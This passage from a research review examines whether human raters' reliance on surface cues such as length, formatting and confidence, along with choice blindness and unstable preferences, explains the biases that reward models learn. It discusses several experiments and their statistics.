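| Crowdworkers and models | 75.0% | 107 | 161 | 32 |

Context made three-way splits rarer, but the crowdworkers were still unanimous on only about a third of requests. For individual pairs of models, only one increase in agreement was statistically significant, from 66% to 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. That increase came in the third condition, where the responses had changed too.

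Agreement was higher, at 77–83%, on requests where one response met more of the listed needs than the other. The context may have helped raters see that difference. However, the paper's no-context baseline for this comparison is identical to its figures for AI judges, so it seems to be a mistake. Leaving out requests where both responses met equally many needs would also tend to raise agreement, even if the context had no effect.

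Malaviya and colleagues stress that context can reverse which model wins. The next table shows the percentage of requests on which most crowdworkers preferred each model. The rest were ties, and the table excludes requests with no majority.

| Models compared | Nobody had context | Crowdworkers only | Crowdworkers and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
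| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Two of the three human rankings reversed when both the crowdworkers and the models had the context, perhaps simply because GPT-4o and Gemma used it better than their rivals. No ranking changed when only the crowdworkers had it. Giving AI judges the context reversed all three rankings, though their instructions were to favour the response that met more of the listed needs.

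One change in the crowdworkers' choices does fit the substitution account. The majority verdict was a tie on 18 requests without context and on 35 when only the crowdworkers had context. Perhaps people who didn't know what the user needed chose between equally useful responses based on something else, such as style. But 12 of the 17 additional ties came from the comparison of Claude and Llama.

The extra ties could also come from a second change in the procedure. Crowdworkers who had the context checked whether each response met each listed need before giving an overall verdict, while those without it gave only the verdict. Someone who has just ticked the same boxes for both responses may feel obliged to call them equal. The checking could also have drawn attention to content, as the list of errors may have done for some raters in Hosking and colleagues' study. A group that had the context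 but no boxes to tick would have separated the effect of the context from that of the checking.

### Fewer reasons about style

The researchers' main evidence about surface cues comes from the raters' written reasons, which they had GPT-4o sort into two groups. Surface-level reasons concerned clarity, conciseness, formatting, tone or length. Content-level reasons concerned relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail or fit with the context. When raters saw the added context, the share of surface-level reasons fell by 5–7 percentage points.

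Part of that fall may be automatic, because raters can cite fit with the context only when they are given context. Suppose that 40 of 100 reasons are about style. If raters add 15 reasons about context and drop none of the others, the share about style falls to 35%, even though style matters to them as much as before.

The two groups of reasons also overlap, since calling a response too long counts as a surface-level reason and calling it too detailed counts as a content-level one. Some of the follow-up questions were about the user's preferred length, format or tone, so a rater who preferred a short answer might have been following the user's wishes.

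Even a genuine fall would be consistent with all three explanations of why surface cues decide hard pairs. If raters give length a fixed weight, length changes fewer verdicts once they can see a difference in content, so they might honestly mention it less. Raters who draw sensible inferences from length would also need it less when they know more. Researchers could test whether the weight itself fell by comparing how often crowdworkers chose the longer response in the same pairs with and without context.

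Context also helps only with vague requests, which have no best answer until someone specifies what the user needs. The savings question has a correct answer that takes work to find, and knowing the user's age or reason for saving would not expose the mistake in the long response. A follow-up answer such as "I want a detailed explanation" might even count in that response's favour. The study probably included few pairs like this, since the AI models generating the context were told that questions with straightforward answers don't need any.

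### Reasons for choices people did not make

The fall in surface-level reasons means little if people don't know why they choose, and psychologists have doubted for decades that they do. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead cited differences that did not exist.

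In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to preference pairs. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

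AI models compared each written reason with both responses, without knowing whether the participant had objected. They sorted the reasons into those that fitted the response the participant had chosen, those that fitted the response shown in its place, and those too general to trace to either.

| Kind of reason | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 (9.0%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
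| Fits the chosen response | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response gave |
| Fits the swapped response | 42 (21.0%) | Praise for a clear list of steps that only the swapped response had |
| Too general to trace | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose a response explaining that people had associated Venus, which is bright in the morning sky, with the Devil. The next page showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant wrote that this response "provides specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

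If Malaviya and colleagues had collected that reason, GPT-4o would presumably have classed it as content-level, because it concerns accuracy. But the participant was praising the accuracy of a response that they had turned down and that contains errors. So a reason about content doesn't prove that a rater checked the content, or even that content influenced the choice.

Stated reasons still have some value, however. Of the 111 reasons that the coders could trace to one response when the participant had not objected, 69 (62%) fitted the response the participant had chosen. People evidently remembered something about that response, though what they remembered may not have decided their choice. The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. In a second round of coding, three more AI models reviewed the reasons that seemed to fit the swapped response, and Wu reclassified 13.

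### How much choice blindness proves

Wu's experiment had 50 participants and is reported in a single preprint. The 9% probably understates how often people noticed the swap. Eleven participants objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have assumed the website had made a mistake and carried on with the paid task, or realised only when the questionnaire prompted them.

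The page also showed one response alone, without an A or B label, so participants had to remember which one they had chosen, whereas annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen. Some swaps may have been hard to spot, because two responses could differ in as little as about a tenth of their characters. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many pairs may have been near ties. A person who thinks two responses are about equally good can honestly find merit in either.

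For attribute substitution, the more basic problem is that missing a swap does not mean that a cue decided the choice. A participant could read both responses, choose one for a good reason and then forget its wording. Wu did not vary length or any other cue, and the pairs had no independently established content gap. Nor does the 9% measure how many preference labels are wrong, because participants had already chosen when the swap took place. (Wu examines the effect of wrong labels separately, by corrupting training data.)

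A modified version could show more about what raters attend to. After a rater chooses the long savings answer, the next page could show it with only the total changed or only the headings removed. A rater who had judged by appearance should be more likely to notice the missing headings, while one who had worked through the sum should be more likely to notice the new total. The two changes would need to be equally noticeable to people who had read the answer closely, which the researchers could check with a separate group.

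### The same pairs three days later

Researchers can also study how reliable choices are without asking for reasons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal facts about them. The ten who repeated some comparisons three days later preferred the same response 68% of the time (74% after a strong first preference and 59% after a slight one). With only 75 comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

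It would be wrong to conclude that participants had invented the other 32% of their preferences. Suppose a rater has probability p of choosing a particular response each time they see a pair. The probability that two choices match is

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A rater who leans clearly towards one response and chooses it four times in five would therefore be this inconsistent. The same calculation gives a p of about 0.85 for the strong preferences and 0.71 for the slight ones. The real values are probably a little higher, because participants could call the responses "about the same", and doing so on the second occasion counted as a mismatch.

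Inconsistency is not a sign of attribute substitution either. A rater who always chose by length would repeat nearly every choice three days later, because the responses' lengths would not have changed. If anything, the 68% repeat rate counts against the idea that a single obvious cue decided most of these comparisons.

The study also looked at which features went with winning in 291 comparisons where a participant had a strong preference. Headings and length had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation would raise an even chance of winning to about 66% for headings, 64% for length, and 60% for the relevance of the personal facts to the question.

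These participants had all the context they needed, since they were judging answers to their own questions. Still, their choices don't clearly show that people with context go by appearance. They were asked which answer they would prefer to receive, so someone who likes headings could validly choose an answer for its headings. The researchers had also selected pairs with large differences in substance and did not vary length independently, so longer answers could have won because they contained more useful information.

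### Ratings made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters have no preference to report. They draw on survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and people give them because the task demands an answer. In other cases, people form a preference but construct it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

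Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. A user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave ratings of 87 and 54 on two occasions to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the first case as a non-attitude. They think the second is a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

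They found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's ratings of identical responses differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view. The classification depended largely on whether a coder could think of a plausible reason to care about the response, and they acknowledge that this is a matter of interpretation. The person who rated "Hi there!" might also have been comparing it with other replies or using the scale carelessly.

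The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. The paper's wider estimates are hard to reconcile. In its main analysis of PRISM, a person's ratings of similar material differ by 15 points or more 20% of the time. In a check of the same dataset, with the same similarity threshold but far more pairs, the figure is about 55%.

A non-attitude differs from attribute substitution because the rater answers more or less at random instead of answering an easier question. A constructed preference can be substitution if the rater thinks of how long or confident a response is, but it can also be a reasonable judgment that happens to emphasise one real merit over another. The argument is strongest for matters of taste and value, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly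 better. It applies less to the savings pair, where the long answer is wrong whether or not the rater has a settled preference.

### Letting raters say they are unsure

Among other remedies, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. Developers could then look for requests or instructions that produce many such answers. Survey researchers have found that offering an "I don't know" option substantially changes the distribution of answers.

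This option would let raters report that they suspect a difference they can't find. Without it, they may declare a tie, which should mean that the responses are equally good. Separating the two answers would help distinguish near ties from hidden differences. The developer could then discard the near ties and send the other pairs to someone with the time and knowledge to check them.

The option to abstain helps only if raters realise that they can't judge. People who gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident than usual, so some raters might welcome a chance to abstain. But a rater who finds the long savings answer convincing has no reason to do so. If abstaining is quick and carries no penalty, some raters will also skip difficult pairs that they could have worked out. Developers could estimate how often each of these happens by including pairs with known answers.

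Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's comparisons, with at least 20 others before each repeat, at an added cost of 5–10%. This would identify people who answer at random, but not those who reliably choose the longer response. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can apply the wrong criterion consistently.

### The evidence that does not rely on reasons

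If we set aside stated reasons, Malaviya and colleagues' study offers no direct evidence that context makes raters rely less on surface cues. Agreement and ties still increased, but checking the listed needs could have caused both increases. We would also have to give much less weight to the programmers' statements in Kabir and colleagues' study that thorough explanations had misled them, and to the evaluators' comments in Oliveira and colleagues' study.

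The better evidence that surface cues influence raters doesn't depend on people knowing what influenced them, because it compares what they did under different conditions. Lawyers chose the excellent output less often when it was the shorter one. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive text than in cautious text, although the researchers found more. Broken links increased trust as much as valid ones. But none of these results establishes that people gave the cue more weight because the content was hard to judge.

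## Do reward models learn these errors from raters?

If raters tend to choose the longer or more confident response, a reward model trained on their choices should learn the same tendency. Reward models do show such preferences, but raters are not the only possible cause. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, which may already have biases, and they often train it on labels from other AI models as well as from people. A reward model may also use length to predict qualities it can't detect, even if its raters judged those qualities perfectly.

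### People and reward models judging the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with reward models' choices on pairs of responses that exaggerate one feature at a time. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too much with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

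To make a pair, GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature. For length, the researchers told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. In one pair about exercise, the jargon version replaced "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis".

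Each feature had 100 pairs. For four of the features, the raters were crowdworkers from the United States and the United Kingdom, 300 per feature, hired through the recruitment website Prolific. All had approval rates of at least 99% and had passed a test for AI tasks. Each judged at most three pairs, could declare a tie, and had to justify the choice in writing. They were paid $1 per submission. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the label. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those.

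On average, four reward models preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for the human labels and +0.36 for the labels of a strong reward model.

These averages hide large differences between the features. The table shows how often each group chose the exaggerated version.

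| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly lower than people | About 50% |

This is the strongest evidence that raters aren't the only source of these errors. If people mildly dislike padding and jargon when these stand out, rater errors can't easily be the only reason reward models favour them more than people do. But the argument doesn't apply to sycophancy, or to structure, which people liked about as much as the reward models did.

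The 40% disagreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human verdicts were unstable. On length, 89 pairs had a majority for one response, and the published agreement rate implies that all three crowdworkers agreed on only about 14 of them. If people lean towards the shorter response but otherwise vote at random, two panels with the same lean would disagree on about 45% of pairs. The gap between 33.7% and 60.1% is more informative, because a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

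### Would raters notice the padding?

The experiment may have made the cues too obvious. When two responses make nearly the same points, a rater can see that the extra words in one add little. The instructions also told crowdworkers to pay close attention to content and formatting. In an ordinary pair, the longer response usually differs in substance too, so raters can't easily tell how much of its appeal comes from its length. Raters who rejected obvious padding might still choose the long savings answer.

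Attribute substitution also requires a hard judgment, but the length pairs left raters little to judge except length. The experiment therefore doesn't show what raters do when a long response contains a hidden error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable. This could explain their result for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the experiment. But the correlation between length and preference was about the same in both sets, so noticeability doesn't obviously explain the result for length.

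A larger problem with that comparison is that AI models chose most of the preferred responses in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human choices. All four reward models learned from a collection called Skywork. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), another reward model called ArmoRM labelled 73% of the original 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and people labelled 17%.

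Nearly half of the human-labelled pairs concern safety, and their labels follow the rule that refusing is better if the request is harmful and complying is better if it is not. Only 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total, have labels based on human ratings of helpfulness. The reward models in the experiment used a later version of the collection, with about 77,000 pairs.

So the experiment compares reward models with people, but mostly not with the people or AI models that supplied their labels. ArmoRM may have its own preference for long answers, or it may have picked one up from human raters at an earlier stage. Each pair in Liu and colleagues' source data consisted of the responses ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of five, which would strengthen any such preference. The gap between people and reward models is real, but it doesn't measure how accurately a reward model copies its own raters.

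### Formatting preferences in human votes

Human votes favour some of the same features that reward models do. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. These are only correlations, and AI models that give better answers may also write more and use more formatting.

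Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, ran a broader analysis that controlled for length. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to find recurring differences between the responses in seven preference datasets, and estimated how each difference affected the chance of winning. In the Chatbot Arena dataset, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a 19 percentage point higher win rate. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a 48 percentage point lower win rate.

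Not all of these choices should be counted as errors. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, and someone asking for travel ideas may find a list more useful than paragraphs. They estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs, so a model trained on everyone's choices would serve those people badly even if nobody had made a mistake.

Other preferences varied between datasets. Responses with flippant jokes tended to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lose in Anthropic's dataset. Chatbot Arena users liked an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it. A reward model's preferences could therefore depend heavily on which datasets its developer combines, and different reward models may learn different rater biases.

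There is good evidence that reward models learn whatever preferences their labels contain. Zhang and colleagues tested several models on pairs of responses that were identical except for one formatting feature. One of the models, FsfairX, was trained on a mix of datasets in which preferred responses more often contained lists and bold text, and less often contained emojis and exclamation marks. It scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5%, but the version with emojis higher in only 15%.

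They also removed every pair containing bold text or lists from the training data and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added a few hundred pairs in which the preferred response had bold text and the other was the same response without it. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, but the model now chose bold text 88% of the time. Adding the same proportion of list pairs raised the rate for lists to 77.5%.

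A small number of consistent labels can produce a strong bias, so people's mild preferences are weaker evidence that raters aren't the source of it. But the added pairs were unusually consistent, because the two responses differed only in bold text and the one with bold text was always labeled better. In ordinary pairs, raters' choices are much noisier and the responses differ in many ways at once.

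AI labels could have the same effect. ArmoRM, which labelled most of the original Skywork data, chose bold text in 98% of Zhang and colleagues' test pairs. A reward model trained on Skywork could therefore learn to favour bold text even if its human raters were indifferent to it.

### Learning the wrong lesson from good ratings

A reward model can also develop a bias that its raters don't have. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than others. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After looking at examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices might penalise responses that discuss sustainability even when a user asks about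 it.

Length can mislead a reward model in a similar way. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of training pairs, and raters always choose the better response. A reward model that detects length but not quality fits these choices best by scoring the longer response about 0.85 points above the shorter one. It will score the long savings answer higher, although no rater chose a response for its length. In the cue-weight model, the raters' w_s is zero, but the reward model gives length a positive weight because length predicts the content gap.

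Real reward models can judge some content, so they should rely on length less than this one does. But they can still use length as a substitute for the content they can't judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different ways of scoring responses can fit the same preference data. More ratings of the same kind might not reveal whether a model rewards completeness or merely length. Pairs in which the shorter response is better would help, because the two explanations predict different choices for those pairs.

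### What random errors do to a reward model

Raters also make mistakes unrelated to length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that reward models are fairly robust to random errors but learn consistent ones. In its example, when the preference rate shifts from 50% to 53%, the best-fitting score difference rises from zero to about 0.12 points.

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment tested people's memory of their choices, also trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of them. Wu did this with two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

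Reversing 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average margin, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, halved for DeBERTa when about 16% of the labels were wrong and for Gemma when about 33% were.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why accuracy can hold up while margins shrink. Let p be the probability that raters choose response A, and s the share of labels that someone reverses at random. The probability that the label favours A becomes

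p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

As long as s is below 50%, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p, so the best-fitting reward model still ranks the responses correctly. But the scores move closer together. If p is 90% and s is 30%, p′ is 66%, and the score difference falls from 2.2 points to 0.66. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so measuring it can leave most of the damage undetected.

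Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. The first choice left most of the reward signal intact, while the second nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the resulting model disagreed with the original on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second, compared with 44% after Wu reversed half the labels at random.

If this result holds up, errors on close pairs could be especially harmful, and attribute substitution predicts that errors will concentrate on hard pairs. But the result is surprising, because reversing the labels on the clearest pairs should do more damage. Reversing the labels moves the best-fitting score difference by only 0.4 points when raters choose A 55% of the time, compared with 4.4 points when they choose A 90% of the time. Wu does not explain why the result departs from this expectation or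 say which model supplied the margins, and the finding needs replication.

A small margin also doesn't necessarily mean that people find a pair hard. If most raters confidently choose the long savings answer, a reward model trained on their choices may give it a large lead, even though reversing the label on that pair would correct an error.

### Length when the labels are noise

Wu's most relevant finding here is that the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% or 20% of them reversed, and to 0.29 with 30% reversed. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Wu also reports a further rise to 0.39 with half the labels reversed, but that is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures. The Pearson correlation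 with half reversed was 0.15.

Reversing labels at random weakens every pattern in them, including any human preference for length they already contained, so that preference can't explain why the correlation grew. A likely reason is that length is easy to learn. Every pair provides some evidence about length, whereas a particular mistake in reasoning may appear in only a few. When the labels become noisier, the model can still learn a simple pattern that appears across thousands of pairs, even if it can no longer learn many subtler ones.

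Random mistakes, such as a tired rater's careless clicks, could therefore increase a reward model's reliance on length even if those mistakes don't favour longer responses.

Reversing half the labels removes any systematic information about which response is better or whether raters like length. Any consistent relationship between length and score must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the language model Wu started with. Wu describes the scores as ordered by length, which is too strong because a correlation of 0.39 means length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank.

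The model also gave most responses nearly the same score. But a small difference can still matter when a developer uses the model to select the highest-scoring response. Wu tested this by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and using the noise-trained model to choose the best one for each prompt. The chosen responses were no better than randomly chosen ones, according to the reward model trained on the original labels. Because that model served as the standard of quality, the test would not reveal any errors it had learned from the original raters.

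### Preferences that ratings leave in place

Other evidence confirms that the starting model matters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from two language model families, Llama and Gemma, on the same preference data with the same training settings (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. Differences between raters can't explain this, since both had the same labels. However, the study measured scores for single words, not preferences for length or formatting.

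Developers can also change a bias by selecting different training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between an incorrect answer and a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected data to reduce length bias, were less likely to choose it when it was padded. Raters' fondness for long answers can't explain this opposite bias.

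All five models still penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Raters are a more plausible source of this bias. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment overlooked more errors in assertive text, and Movva and colleagues found that responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected a question had a win rate 14 points lower in Anthropic's dataset. But a direct answer is often more useful, so a reward model could learn to penalise uncertainty from raters' reasonable choices as well as their mistaken ones.

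Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model and added a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

To measure how much raters contribute to a reward model's errors, researchers could train reward models from the same language model on the same pairs, changing only the labels. One set of labels would come from raters and another from specialists who had checked the content. A third would be the specialists' labels with some reversed at random to match the raters' error rate on each kind of pair. If the model trained on the raters' labels favoured length more than the one trained on the randomly reversed labels, the cause would be the tendency of the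 raters' errors to favour longer responses, not just the number of errors.
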